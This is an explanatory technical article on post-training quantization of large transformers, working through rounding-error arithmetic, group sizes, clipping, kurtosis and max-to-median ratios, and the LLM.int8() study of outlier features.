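# Kurtosis, outliers and quantization error in large transformers, and where the outlier explanation fails

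## How quantization turns a model's numbers into a coarse grid

Quantization replaces a neural network's high-precision numbers with the nearest points on a small, evenly spaced grid. Developers usually train a network with 16 or 32 bits per number. An 8-bit grid (INT8) has 256 points and a 4-bit grid (INT4) only 16, so the quantized model uses much less memory and usually runs faster. It also predicts text a little worse, and sometimes much worse, because rounding changes nearly every number in it.

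Post-training quantization (PTQ) converts a finished model without training it further, whereas quantization-aware training simulates the rounding during training so that the model can adapt to it. In their survey *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models*, Rakka, Fournarakis and colleagues (2025) describe PTQ as the most widely used way to compress language models, because retraining a model with billions of parameters is often impractical.

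### Weights, activations and why developers quantize them

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the length of this list the model dimensionality; in the original 2017 transformer it was 512. The list passes through a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks. Each block computes an update from the list and adds it back, so each position in the list carries through from the first block to the last. Each position is a hidden dimension, also called a feature or channel in the quantization literature.

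Inside a block, the model multiplies these lists by large matrices of learned numbers, called weights, which stay the same once training ends. The numbers it computes while processing text are called activations, and they change with every input. In models with 6.7 billion or more parameters, the matrices of the attention and feed-forward layers hold about 95% of the parameters and account for 65–85% of the computation, according to *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022). Quantization therefore focuses on these matrix multiplications.

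The most obvious gain is memory. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, which take up 350 GB at 16 bits each. Google's Gemma 3 27B needs 54 GB of GPU memory at 16 bits and 14.1 GB at INT4, according to Rakka and colleagues. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. They would take up 5.6 TB at 16 bits and 1.4 TB at 4 bits.

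Quantization also speeds up generation. A language model writes one token at a time, and for every token the processor has to fetch weights from memory again. *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) and *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) both identify these memory transfers as the main limit on generation speed. Smaller weights take less time to transfer. Rakka and colleagues note that on one Nvidia H100 processor, Llama 3 8B produces about 136 tokens per second at 16 bits, 159 at INT8 and 212 at INT4. Low-bit arithmetic also takes less computation. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021) estimates that going from 32 to 8 bits cuts storage by a factor of 4 and the computation needed for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16.

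### Quantizing and restoring one row

Suppose a row contains the weights 0.70, −0.32, 0.11, −0.03, 0.24 and −0.50. Storing them at 4 bits requires one rule that turns each weight into a small integer and another that turns the integer back into an approximate weight.

The simplest rule is symmetric quantization, which Dettmers and colleagues call absmax. It uses the integers from −7 to 7 and leaves the sixteenth level idle. The distance between neighbouring grid points is the step size, and the largest magnitude in the row sets it:

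step = largest magnitude / (2^(b−1) − 1), where b is the number of bits.

Here the step is 0.70 / 7 = 0.10. Quantization divides each weight by the step and rounds the result to the nearest integer, so −0.32 becomes −3.2 and then −3. Multiplying the integer by the step restores an approximate weight, −0.30. The model stores the integers and one step size for the row.

Asymmetric quantization, or zeropoint quantization, fits the grid to the actual range of the row, from its minimum to its maximum. The step is (maximum − minimum) / (2^b − 1), here 1.20 / 15 = 0.08. The integers run from 0 to 15, and the one that represents zero is called the zero point. It equals −minimum / step, rounded to the nearest integer, so here 0.50 / 0.08 = 6.25 rounds to 6. Quantizing a weight means dividing it by the step, rounding, and adding 6. Restoring it means subtracting 6 and multiplying by the step.

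| Original weight | Symmetric integer | Restored (step 0.10) | Asymmetric integer | Restored (step 0.08) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 | 15 | 0.72 |
| −0.32 | −3 | −0.30 | 2 | −0.32 |
| 0.11 | 1 | 0.10 | 7 | 0.08 |
| −0.03 | 0 | 0.00 | 6 | 0.00 |
| 0.24 | 2 | 0.20 | 9 | 0.24 |
| −0.50 | −5 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.48 |

Because the zero point is a whole number, real zero always falls exactly on the grid. Nagel and colleagues explain that this matters because networks often produce exact zeros, for instance when they pad an input, and an error on each one would add up.

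Rounding moves a weight that lies within the grid by at most half a step, which is 0.05 on the symmetric grid and 0.04 on the asymmetric one. The smaller step lowers this limit but does not necessarily reduce the error on each weight. In this row the absolute errors add up to 0.10 on both grids, and the advantage of a smaller step appears only as an average over many numbers. The number of bits has a much larger effect. With 8 bits the symmetric step would be 0.70 / 127, or about 0.0055, which is about 18 times smaller than with 4 bits.

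The asymmetric grid helps most when the numbers lie mainly on one side of zero. If a row contains no negative numbers, a symmetric grid leaves half its integers unused. The asymmetric grid requires extra arithmetic, because the zero points add terms to every matrix multiplication, and Dettmers and colleagues observe that practitioners rarely use this method despite its higher precision.

The grid doesn't have to reach the largest number. A symmetric grid with a step of 0.08 ends at 0.56, so the weight 0.70 is clipped, meaning it is rounded to the last grid point, with an error of 0.14, while the errors of the other five weights add up to 0.08 instead of 0.10. Widening the grid reduces clipping but increases rounding error.

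Most papers use "scale" or "scale factor" to mean the step size, but Dettmers and colleagues use "scale" for the reciprocal, 127 divided by the largest magnitude, so a large scale in their paper means a fine grid rather than a coarse one. Lin and colleagues divide the largest magnitude by 2^(b−1), which is 8 at 4 bits, where the formula above divides by 7. This makes their step an eighth smaller at 4 bits, but the difference is negligible at 8 bits.

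### Granularity

Granularity is how many numbers share one step size. Per-tensor quantization uses a single step for a whole matrix. Suppose the matrix contains the row above and another row whose weights never exceed 0.04 in magnitude. With a shared step of 0.10, every weight in the second row rounds to zero. Per-row quantization (often called per-channel) gives that row its own step of about 0.006, so its weights no longer all round to zero.

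Per-group quantization goes further and divides each row into small groups, typically of 128 weights, each with its own step. At 4 bits, 128 weights occupy 512 bits, so a 16-bit step adds about 3% to the storage. Rakka and colleagues describe groups as particularly effective at 4 bits, and Armstrong (2026), in *When Flat Minima Fail*, calls 128 the standard size in deployment. Some developers use smaller groups. Moonshot distributes Kimi K3 in a 4-bit floating-point format with groups of 32, while the model card *Kimi-K3-W4AFP8* describes converting most of the model's weights to INT4 in groups of 128.

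### Weight-only and weight-and-activation quantization

In weight-only quantization, the weights are stored as small integers, and the processor restores them to 16 bits just before multiplying them by the activations. The usual shorthand for 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations is W4A16. A typical example is Red Hat's *Kimi-K2-Instruct-quantized.w4a16* (2025), an INT4 version of an earlier Moonshot model that needs about 75% less GPU memory. Storing the weights in 4 bits removes most of the memory traffic, but the multiplication still uses 16-bit arithmetic.

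Quantizing both weights and activations, as in W8A8 or W4A4, also reduces the compute needed for matrix multiplication. Each output is a sum of activation-weight products over the hidden dimensions. If all the activations in that sum share one step and all the weights share another, both steps can be factored out. The processor then sums products of integers and multiplies by the two steps once, at the end.

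That shortcut limits how finely step sizes can vary across activations. A separate step for each hidden dimension would put a different factor on every product, so the products could no longer be summed directly as integers. The common compromise is one step per token. Rakka and colleagues consider this convenient but not ideal, because activations vary more across hidden dimensions than across tokens. Activations are also harder to quantize because a few of them are enormous. *CodeGEMM* (2025) puts the largest at more than 2,000 times the typical value, and gives this as a reason many researchers quantize only the weights.

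### Plain rounding and calibration

Round-to-nearest, the procedure in the table, uses only the weights and keeps each restored weight close to its original. But the next layer depends on the output of the multiplication, and the same rounding error changes that output more when the weight is multiplied by a large activation than by a small one. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues therefore distinguish the weight error, the difference between original and restored weights, from the reconstruction error, the difference between the layer's outputs before and after quantization. Reducing the reconstruction error requires information about the activations, so one first runs a small sample of text through the model, a step called calibration.

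Two calibrated methods recur throughout the literature. GPTQ (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) rounds a layer's weights column by column, and after each column it adjusts the weights not yet rounded to cancel part of the error. AWQ (Lin and colleagues) multiplies the weights that act on the largest activations by a factor before rounding and divides those activations by the same factor, which shrinks the errors that would matter most.

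Activation quantization often relies on calibration too, since the range of the activations is unknown until text has passed through the model. *DualQuant* (2026) avoids calibration by deriving its rescaling factors from the weights alone. It matches or surpasses SmoothQuant, an established calibrated method, on most of the models and 4-bit formats in its tests.

Calibration makes sense when preparing a model for release, but it repairs some of the damage from rounding. This may be a reason to skip it when measuring how well training has left the weights suited to a coarse grid. Armstrong uses plain rounding for this purpose, while Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues base their main results on GPTQ, so their 4-bit results measure different things.

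### Perplexity and the quantization gap

Perplexity is the usual measure of the damage quantization does to a language model. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text. Its loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually followed, and perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. If a model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. A lower perplexity is better. Perplexities are hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently, but a model and its quantized copy use the same tokens.

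The quantization gap, in Armstrong's definition, is the percentage by which perplexity rises:

gap = (perplexity after − perplexity before) / perplexity before × 100%.

Lin and colleagues quantized OPT-6.7B, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, to 3 bits in groups of 128. Plain rounding raised its perplexity from 10.86 at 16 bits to 23.54, an increase of 117%. AWQ raised it to 11.39, an increase of 5%. They also tried keeping 1% of the weight channels at 16 bits and rounding the rest. Keeping the channels that met the largest activations again gave a perplexity of 11.39. Keeping the channels with the largest weights gave 22.37, hardly better than rounding everything, so the size of a weight was a poor guide to how much its rounding error would hurt.

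Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues instead report the gap as the relative rise in the loss, before the exponential that turns it into perplexity. For the plainly rounded OPT-6.7B, that rise would be about 32%, compared with 117% in perplexity. Percentages from papers that use different measures need conversion before they can be compared.

### The outlier explanation

The step size must be large enough for the grid to cover the largest number that shares it, so a single extreme weight or activation makes the grid coarser for all the others. According to the outlier explanation, models lose accuracy under quantization because they contain such values, so a model with fewer or milder outliers should lose less.

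Dettmers and colleagues made the case for large 8-bit models in 2022, and much of the work since then has tried to remove outliers, spread them out or keep them from forming. The first half of the outlier explanation is arithmetic. The second half is a prediction about whole networks, and it is still an open question whether it holds for weights as well as activations, at 4 bits as well as 8, and between two models, or two points in one model's training, that differ in more than their outliers.

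## How one extreme value enlarges the rounding error of all the others

In the outlier explanation, the range of the numbers that share a grid determines the step size, which determines how large a typical rounding error is.

### From the range to the rounding error

On an asymmetric grid the step is the range divided by 2^b − 1, and rounding moves a number by at most half a step in either direction. If the step is small compared with the spread of the numbers, every error in that interval is about equally likely. *StatQAT* (2026) derives the average squared error from this assumption:

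average squared error = (1 / step) × ∫ e² de, from −step/2 to step/2, = step² / 12.

The errors average out to zero, so this is also their variance. Putting the two formulas together gives

error variance ≈ range² / (12 × (2^b − 1)²).

*IMC-CLINIC* (2026), a paper on chips that multiply matrices with analog circuits, describes step² / 12 as the standard approximation of the error variance. At a fixed number of bits, doubling the range doubles the step and therefore quadruples the error variance. Each extra bit divides the variance by about four.

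Treating rounding error as random noise is still an approximation, because the same weight on the same grid always produces the same error. *Contraction-Gauge Preconditioning for Quantized Matrix Multiplication* (Sao, Miniskar and colleagues, 2026) compared a random-noise model of this kind with the errors that ordinary rounding produced in twelve matrix products from a trained image classifier. The median rank correlation between predicted and actual errors was 0.937 at 8 bits and 0.918 at 4 bits, so the noise model was almost as accurate on the coarser grid.

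The approximation breaks down when the step is much larger than most of the numbers. Those numbers all round to zero, so the error on each one is the number itself. The error variance then levels off at the variance of the numbers instead of continuing to grow with the square of the step. Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues (2025) show this for very large groups in *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization*.

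### One weight of 20 among 128

Kuzmin, Nagel and colleagues (2023), in *Pruning vs Quantization*, note that many trained weights roughly follow a normal distribution. In a typical group of 128 weights drawn from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the smallest weight is about −2.6 and the largest about 2.6, so the range is 5.2. At 4 bits the step is 5.2 / 15 = 0.35 and the error variance is 0.35² / 12 = 0.010. The weights have a variance of 1, so the error variance is about 1% of theirs.

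If one of the 128 weights changes to 20, the range becomes 22.6, the step 22.6 / 15 = 1.5, and the error variance 1.5² / 12 = 0.19. That is 19 times as large as before, although the other 127 weights have not changed.

The 127 ordinary weights now round to only five grid points, −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3. About 70 of them round to zero, up from about 18 before the change, while 54 round to ±1.5 and three to ±3. The outlier uses one more grid point, and the other ten, between 3 and 20, are unused.

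The outlier itself is rounded to 19.6, an error of only 2%. A symmetric grid reproduces it exactly, because the largest magnitude always falls on the last grid point, but it gives the other weights even larger rounding errors. Its step is 20 / 7 = 2.9, so about 85% of the ordinary weights round to zero, and their error variance is about 0.6. The formula would give 0.68, so the error has begun to level off.

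Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-optimal Quantization Based on Flatness*, reach the general result that the total squared error grows with the square of the outlier, as long as the ordinary weights have not all been rounded to zero.

At 8 bits the same group, with the outlier still in it, has a step of 22.6 / 255 = 0.089 and an error variance of about 0.0007. That is 19 times the 8-bit variance without the outlier, but only about a fifteenth of the 4-bit variance without it. The outlier would have to reach about 86 before the 8-bit grid became as coarse as the outlier-free 4-bit grid. Some activations are that extreme relative to their neighbours, which is one reason outliers can matter even at 8 bits.

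The harm to the whole model is far from proportional to the size of the error. *MUXQ* (Lee, Kim and Kim, 2026) lowered the precision of the activations in GPT-2 small, a language model with about 0.1 billion parameters, while keeping its weights at 8 bits. Each bit removed should roughly quadruple the error variance. Perplexity was 25.19 at 16 bits, 25.38 at 8, 25.83 at 7, 30.20 at 6 and 152.13 at 5, which corresponds to loss increases over the 16-bit model of 0.008, 0.025, 0.18 and 1.80. The loss barely rose down to 7 bits, then rose sharply over the next two. Loss curvature, which measures how fast the loss rises as the weights move, is one of the factors that determine where the sharp rise begins.

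The size of the activations also determines which rounding errors in a group matter. Sao and colleagues account for this in their error model by weighting the errors in each matrix by the size of the numbers they multiply in the other.

### Why smaller groups help

Extreme values become more likely as a sample grows. A standard normal value beyond ±4 occurs about once in 16,000 draws, so a group of 128 almost never contains one, while a matrix of a million weights contains about 63. The typical range of n such values grows slowly but without limit, roughly as 2√(2 ln n), so even weights without outliers need a coarser grid when more of them share a step size.

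The following table gives typical values at 4 bits, first for standard normal weights alone and then with one of them changed to 20.

| Weights sharing a step | Range | Error variance | Range with one weight of 20 | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.5 | 0.005 | 21.8 | 0.18 |
| 32 | 4.1 | 0.006 | 22.1 | 0.18 |
| 128 | 5.2 | 0.010 | 22.6 | 0.19 |
| 4,096 | 7.2 | 0.019 | 23.6 | 0.21 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.7 | 0.035 | 24.9 | 0.23 |

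Without an outlier, replacing one step per row of 4,096 weights with one step per group of 128 cuts the error variance roughly in half. If the row contains one weight of 20, the same change cuts the average error variance by a factor of about 13, from 0.21 to about 0.016. With groups, the outlier raises the error only in its own group, and the other 31 groups stay at 0.010. The weights that share a step with the outlier gain little from smaller groups, since their error variance stays near 0.2 in every row of the table.

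Egiazarian and colleagues studied two newer 4-bit floating-point formats, MXFP4 and NVFP4, in which groups of 32 and 16 numbers respectively share a step size. Storing the extra step sizes raises the average to 4.25 and 4.5 bits per number. The researchers argue that groups this small already deal with outliers by themselves. They also found that transforming weights and activations to be nearly normally distributed reduced the error in large groups but increased it in groups of 16. This result may not carry over exactly to INT4, because both formats have grids that are finer near zero than an evenly spaced one. But it suggests that heavy tails are mostly a problem for numbers that share a step size with many others.

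Using a separate quantization step for each smaller group of values only helps if the grouping separates the outliers from the rest. In GPT-2 small at 8 bits, Lee and colleagues measured a perplexity of 50.62 with one step per tensor and 25.38 with one step per vector. But activation outliers tend to sit in the same few hidden dimensions for every token, so giving each token its own step still leaves an outlier in each group.

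### Clipping the outlier instead

Clipping the outlier instead of stretching the grid to cover it keeps the grid fine for the ordinary weights. Kuzmin and colleagues write the total expected error as the sum of the rounding error for values inside the grid's range and the clipping error for values outside it.

In the group of 128, clipping turns out to be the worse choice. If the grid still ends at 2.6, the weight of 20 becomes 2.6, and its squared error is 17.4², or about 303. Widening the grid costs the 127 other weights about 0.19 each, which adds up to only 24. A compromise does slightly better than either. If the grid runs from −a to c and n ordinary weights share it, the total squared error at 4 bits is about

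n × (c + a)² / 2,700 + (20 − c)²,

where 2,700 is 12 × 15². For the group of 128 the minimum lies at c = 19, so the best grid clips the outlier only a little.

With more weights, clipping becomes the better choice, because the clipping error occurs once while a wide grid adds rounding error across all the weights. When 1,500 weights share the step, covering the outlier fully and clipping it to the normal range add about the same error, and the best grid ends near 11.7. With a million weights, clipping the outlier to 4.9 adds about 230 to the total squared error, while covering it adds about 194,000. Clipping therefore helps more at coarser granularity, where more weights share a step.

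Clipping also helps large groups that have no outlier. *StatQAT* gives the clipping error of a normal distribution as an integral over the part of each tail beyond the end of the grid. For standard normal weights at 4 bits, adding this to the rounding error gives the following totals:

| Grid ends at | Rounding error | Clipping error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±2 | 0.0057 | 0.0115 | 0.0172 |
| ±2.5 | 0.0091 | 0.0024 | 0.0115 |
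| ±3 | 0.0133 | 0.0004 | 0.0137 |
| ±4 | 0.0237 | 0.0000 | 0.0237 |
| ±4.86 | 0.0350 | 0.0000 | 0.0350 |

The last row of the table uses a grid that covers the full range of a million weights. Ending the grid at 2.5 instead cuts the error to a third. In a group of 128 weights, the extremes are only near ±2.6, so clipping barely reduces the error. Kuzmin and colleagues report a signal-to-noise ratio of 19.1 decibels for the normal distribution at 4 bits with the best range. This corresponds to an error variance of about 0.012, which agrees well with the table.

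The survey *Low-bit Model Quantization for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) lists three common rules for choosing the ends of the grid. The min-max rule sets them at the smallest and largest values. The mean-squared-error rule chooses the ends that minimise the total squared error. The percentile rule sets them at percentiles such as the 1st and 99th.

The choice between the min-max and mean-squared-error rules matters most at low precision. Nagel and colleagues compared them on the weights of MobileNetV2, an image classifier with 71.72% accuracy before quantization. At 8 bits, accuracy was 71.16% with min-max and 71.15% with the mean-squared-error rule. At 4 bits, it was 0.59% and 13.77% with one step per tensor, and 18.40% and 27.17% with one step per channel. Per-channel steps and clipping both helped at 4 bits, but together they recovered less than half of the original accuracy.

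All of these rules treat a unit of squared error as equally harmful wherever it falls, but clipping concentrates the error on the largest values. In *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization*, Kaliaperumal (2026) shows how badly this assumption can fail. BERT-base, a 110-million-parameter language model, was trained on a task with two possible answers, and then its weights and activations were quantized to 8 bits. Accuracy fell from 89.66% to 54.33% with min-max ranges. Ending the activation grid at the 99.9th percentile gave 50.54%, close to guessing. Dividing the hidden dimensions into three groups with separate step sizes gave 66.12%, and keeping the most vulnerable layers at 16 bits gave 89.42%.

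Kaliaperumal concludes that the largest activations carry information the model needs. BERT-base has 768 hidden dimensions, so clipping one value in a thousand can clip a single dominant dimension on about three tokens in four. The result comes from one model on one task, but a rule that reduces the average error can evidently destroy a model if it increases the error on the values that matter most.

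### Excess kurtosis and the max-to-median ratio

Researchers usually summarise how extreme the outliers in a set of numbers are with one of two statistics. Excess kurtosis is the average fourth power of the standardized values, minus 3:

excess kurtosis = average of ((x − mean) / standard deviation)⁴ − 3.

Kurtosis raises each value's distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations, to the fourth power, so values within one standard deviation add very little to it and distant values add a great deal. A normal distribution has an excess kurtosis of 0, and the Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, has 3. A uniform distribution, which is the least sensitive to errors in the step size, has −1.2.

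Changing one of the 128 weights to 20 raises the group's mean to 0.16 and its standard deviation to 2.02. The outlier lies 9.8 standard deviations from the mean, so it contributes 9.8⁴ / 128, or about 72, to the kurtosis. The other 127 weights together add only 0.2, so the excess kurtosis, which is the kurtosis minus 3, is about 70.

The max-to-median ratio (MMR) is the largest magnitude divided by the median magnitude. The median magnitude of a standard normal distribution is 0.67, so the original group has an MMR of 2.6 / 0.67 = 3.9, and the weight of 20 raises it to 30. The MMR fixes the step of a symmetric grid relative to the median magnitude:

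step / median magnitude = MMR / (2^(b−1) − 1).

At 4 bits, a max-to-median ratio (MMR) of 30 gives a quantization step of about 4.2 times the median magnitude, so every weight smaller than about twice the median rounds to zero.

Published values are not always comparable because researchers define these measures differently. Kuzmin and colleagues do not subtract 3, so their normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) first compute the root-mean-square activation of each hidden dimension over many tokens, then take the kurtosis across dimensions without subtracting either the mean or 3. This kurtosis ranges from 1, when all dimensions are equally active, to the number of dimensions. They compute the MMR separately for each token and then average, which gives a value of at least 1 with no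 upper limit. The two measures were highly correlated in their experiments.

Kuzmin and colleagues found that kurtosis is a useful guide to the quantization error of individual tensors. They first tested a heavy-tailed distribution, Student's t with 2 degrees of freedom, cut off at an adjustable distance from zero. Moving the cutoff outward raised the kurtosis and greatly reduced the signal-to-noise ratio after quantization. The cutoff also sets the range, so kurtosis and range rise together in this test. They then examined the weight tensors of 46 PyTorch models and three language models at 2 to 8 bits. Kurtosis predicted well whether a tensor would have less error after quantization or after pruning, which means setting its smallest weights to zero.

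The signal-to-noise ratio understates the error in the ordinary weights when a group contains an outlier, because the outlier counts as part of the signal. In the group of 128 weights that includes a 20, the squared errors add up to about 24 and the squared weights to about 527. The relative error is therefore less than 5% for the whole group, but 19% for the 127 ordinary weights alone.

### Where kurtosis and the step size come apart

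Kurtosis averages over all the values, while the min-max step depends only on the two most extreme ones. Suppose a matrix of a million standard normal weights contains a single weight of 20. That weight adds 20⁴ / 1,000,000 = 0.16 to the average fourth power, so the excess kurtosis is about 0.16, close to the normal distribution's 0. But the range widens from 9.7 to 24.9. If the whole matrix shares one step, the grid becomes about 2.6 times coarser and the error variance about 6.5 times larger. The outlier would be clear from the max-to-median ratio (MMR) of the absolute weights, which would rise from about 7 to 30.

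The same outlier gives very different kurtosis values in groups of different sizes. One weight of 20 produces an excess kurtosis of about 10 among 16 weights, 70 among 128, 32 among 4,096 and 0.16 among a million. The 4-bit step is between 1.4 and 1.7 in all four cases. Kurtosis is therefore a poor guide to the step size unless the group size is known.

The kurtosis of a sample of n values also cannot exceed n, however far away the outlier is, whereas the quantization step has no upper limit. If the outlier in the group of 128 moves from 20 to 200, the step grows ninefold and, at 8 bits, the error variance grows about 80-fold, but the excess kurtosis rises only from 70 to about 122.

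Another limitation is that kurtosis and MMR do not depend on overall scale. If every weight in a matrix becomes ten times larger, both stay the same, while the step grows tenfold and the error variance a hundredfold. This is reasonable for one matrix on its own, since the error remains the same fraction of the weights, but it is misleading when parts of a matrix have different scales. Suppose half the rows are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the other half with a standard deviation of 0.1. The matrix has an excess kurtosis of 2.9, about the same as a Laplace distribution, but no row contains an outlier. Per-row quantization would handle this matrix well, whereas a single shared step would round most of the values in the small rows to zero at 4 bits. Both measures are most informative when computed over exactly the numbers that share a step.

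Averaging kurtosis over a whole model can also hide a problem. If 49 weight matrices have an excess kurtosis of 0 and one has 70, the average is 1.4, the same as in a model whose 50 matrices all have mildly heavy tails and an excess kurtosis of 1.4. Only the first model contains a matrix that could fail badly at 4 bits. The maximum over layers, or the full list, would distinguish the two models.

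Measuring at a single point in the network leaves out every other layer. In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) compute kurtosis and MMR row by row on the output of the last transformer block. They point out that the MMR may predict the error from quantizing one layer but miss the error carried over from earlier layers.

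## LLM.int8() and the outlier features of large language models

Before 2022, researchers had converted transformers to 8 bits only when the models had fewer than 350 million parameters, and they usually needed further training to recover lost accuracy. Dettmers and colleagues studied at what size plain 8-bit conversion fails, and why. They concluded that large transformers have a few hidden dimensions with enormous activations, and that keeping those dimensions at 16 bits, as their method LLM.int8() does, prevents the loss of accuracy.

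### Perplexity from 125 million to 13 billion parameters

In the main experiment, the researchers quantized the weights and activations of five language models, which Meta AI had trained with its fairseq software, to 8 bits in several ways. They then measured perplexity on C4, a large corpus of web text. Absmax quantization uses a symmetric grid and zeropoint quantization an asymmetric one, each with a single step size for a whole tensor. Row-wise quantization gives each token's activations their own step size, and vector-wise quantization also gives each column of the weight matrix its own. "Decomposition" means computing the outlier dimensions in 16 bits.

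| Method | 125M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision (32-bit) | 25.65 | 15.91 | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
| Absmax, per tensor | 87.76 | 16.55 | 15.11 | 14.59 | 19.08 |
| Zeropoint, per tensor | 56.66 | 16.24 | 14.76 | 13.49 | 13.94 |
| Absmax, row-wise | 30.93 | 17.08 | 15.24 | 14.13 | 16.49 |
| Absmax, vector-wise | 35.84 | 16.82 | 14.98 | 14.13 | 16.48 |
| Zeropoint, vector-wise | 25.72 | 15.94 | 14.36 | 13.38 | 13.47 |
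| Absmax, row-wise, with decomposition | 30.76 | 16.19 | 14.65 | 13.25 | 12.46 |
| LLM.int8(): absmax, vector-wise, with decomposition | 25.83 | 15.93 | 14.44 | 13.24 | 12.45 |

Quantizing the 13B model with one absmax step per tensor raises its perplexity by 53%, making it a worse predictor than the 1.3B model quantized the same way. Vector-wise steps reduce the rise to 32%, the zeropoint grid reduces it to 12%, and LLM.int8() eliminates it.

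The researchers also tested OPT models of up to 175 billion parameters on four benchmarks of common sense and text completion. Accuracy with vector-wise absmax quantization fell to chance as the models grew, while LLM.int8() kept the accuracy of the 16-bit models.

### Counting outlier features

To find out what had changed in the larger models, Dettmers and colleagues looked for hidden dimensions with extreme activations. They counted a dimension as an outlier feature if its activations reached a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of the layers and at least 6% of the token positions. They chose 6 because quantization no longer worsened perplexity once they processed every dimension that reached it in 16-bit precision. They set the other two thresholds so that their smallest model would have a single outlier feature. Ordinary dimensions usually stay between −3.5 and 3.5.

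They examined ten models from three organisations, listed here in order of perplexity.

| Model | Perplexity on C4 | Outlier dimensions | Layers affected | Positions affected | Median of the most common outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 117M | 33.5 | 1 | 25% | 6% | −7 |
| GPT-2 345M | 26.0 | 2 | 29% | 18% | 7 |
| Fairseq 125M | 25.7 | 2 | 25% | 22% | −23 |
| GPT-2 762M | 22.6 | 2 | 31% | 16% | −6 |
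| GPT-2 1.5B | 21.0 | 2 | 41% | 35% | −9 |
| Fairseq 1.3B | 15.9 | 4 | 64% | 47% | −21 |
| Fairseq 2.7B | 14.4 | 5 | 52% | 18% | −16 |
| GPT-J 6.0B | 13.8 | 6 | 62% | 28% | −17 |
| Fairseq 6.7B | 13.3 | 6 | 100% | 75% | −40 |
| Fairseq 13B | 12.5 | 7 | 100% | 73% | −58 |

In the 6.7B model, a sequence of 2,048 tokens produces about 150,000 outlier values across all layers, all in the same six hidden dimensions.

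Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the outliers spread from about two thirds of the layers to all of them, which Dettmers and colleagues called a phase shift. But the 6B model is GPT-J, which EleutherAI trained with different software from the 6.7B fairseq model, so part of the jump may reflect differences in training. The next smaller fairseq model has 2.7 billion parameters, so within that family the change could begin anywhere between 2.7 and 6.7 billion.

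When Dettmers and colleagues plotted the same data against perplexity instead of size, the number of outlier dimensions never fell as perplexity improved, and the share of affected layers followed an exponential curve. They concluded that outliers emerge gradually as models become better at prediction, and that size is only one of several causes. But the curve is very steep at its end, where the share of affected layers rises from 62% to 100% while perplexity improves only from 13.8 to 13.3.

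The size of the outliers explains the failure of quantization better than how widespread they are. Every layer of the 6.7B model already contains outliers, yet vector-wise absmax quantization raises its perplexity by 6%, about as much as in the 1.3B model. The large increase comes at 13B, where the share of affected layers and positions is about the same but the median outlier magnitude has grown from 40 to 58. This makes the quantization step about 1.45 times larger and doubles the error variance.

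An outlier of 58 gives an 8-bit absmax grid a step of 58 / 127, or 0.46. Only about 17 grid points cover the ordinary activations, which range from −3.5 to 3.5. That is about as many as a 4-bit grid would give them without the outlier. The zeropoint grid does better because almost all outlier dimensions take values on only one side of zero. A grid from −58 to 3.5 has a step of 0.24, about half as large.

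### What happens when the outlier dimensions are set to zero

Dettmers and colleagues set these dimensions to zero to test whether the models depend on them. Attention, the mechanism by which a token draws on earlier tokens, assigns those tokens probabilities that add up to one. Without the outlier dimensions, the largest probability fell, on average, from about 40% to about 20%. This was measured in each layer separately, so errors in one layer did not affect the next. When the altered activations passed through the whole model, perplexity rose by 600–1,000%.

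Setting seven randomly chosen dimensions to zero, as a control, lowered the largest attention probability by at most 0.3% and raised perplexity by 0.1%. The outlier dimensions are therefore essential to the model, even though they make up only about 0.1% of its features.

Setting a value in these dimensions to zero is an error of 100%, so the resulting damage doesn't establish Dettmers and colleagues' claim that even tiny errors there greatly affect the model. Rounding −58 on a grid with a step of 0.46 changes it by at most 0.4%. The ordinary activations have far larger relative errors, and many of them round to zero, which the researchers describe as the core reason for the failure. LLM.int8() removes both kinds of error at once, so its success cannot show how much each contributed.

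### Why one step per token cannot isolate an outlier dimension

Activations form a matrix with one row per token and one column per hidden dimension. Suppose two tokens have the following activations in four dimensions, the second of which is an outlier feature:

| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 | Dimension 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.9 | −58 | 0.3 | −1.4 |
| Token B | −0.2 | −40 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

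Row-wise quantization gives token A a step of 58 / 127 = 0.46 and token B a step of 40 / 127 = 0.31. Token A's restored activations are 0.91, −58, 0.46 and −1.37. Both steps are coarse because each row has an outlier in dimension 2. Using a separate step for each column would limit the problem to that dimension, but the processor could no longer factor the steps out of the sum.

The quantization error changes the layer's output. Suppose one column of the weight matrix is 0.2, −0.1, 0.5 and 0.3. The three ordinary dimensions of token A should add 0.18 + 0.15 − 0.42 = −0.09 to the output. With the restored activations they add 0.18 + 0.23 − 0.41 = 0.00, while the outlier still contributes exactly 5.8.

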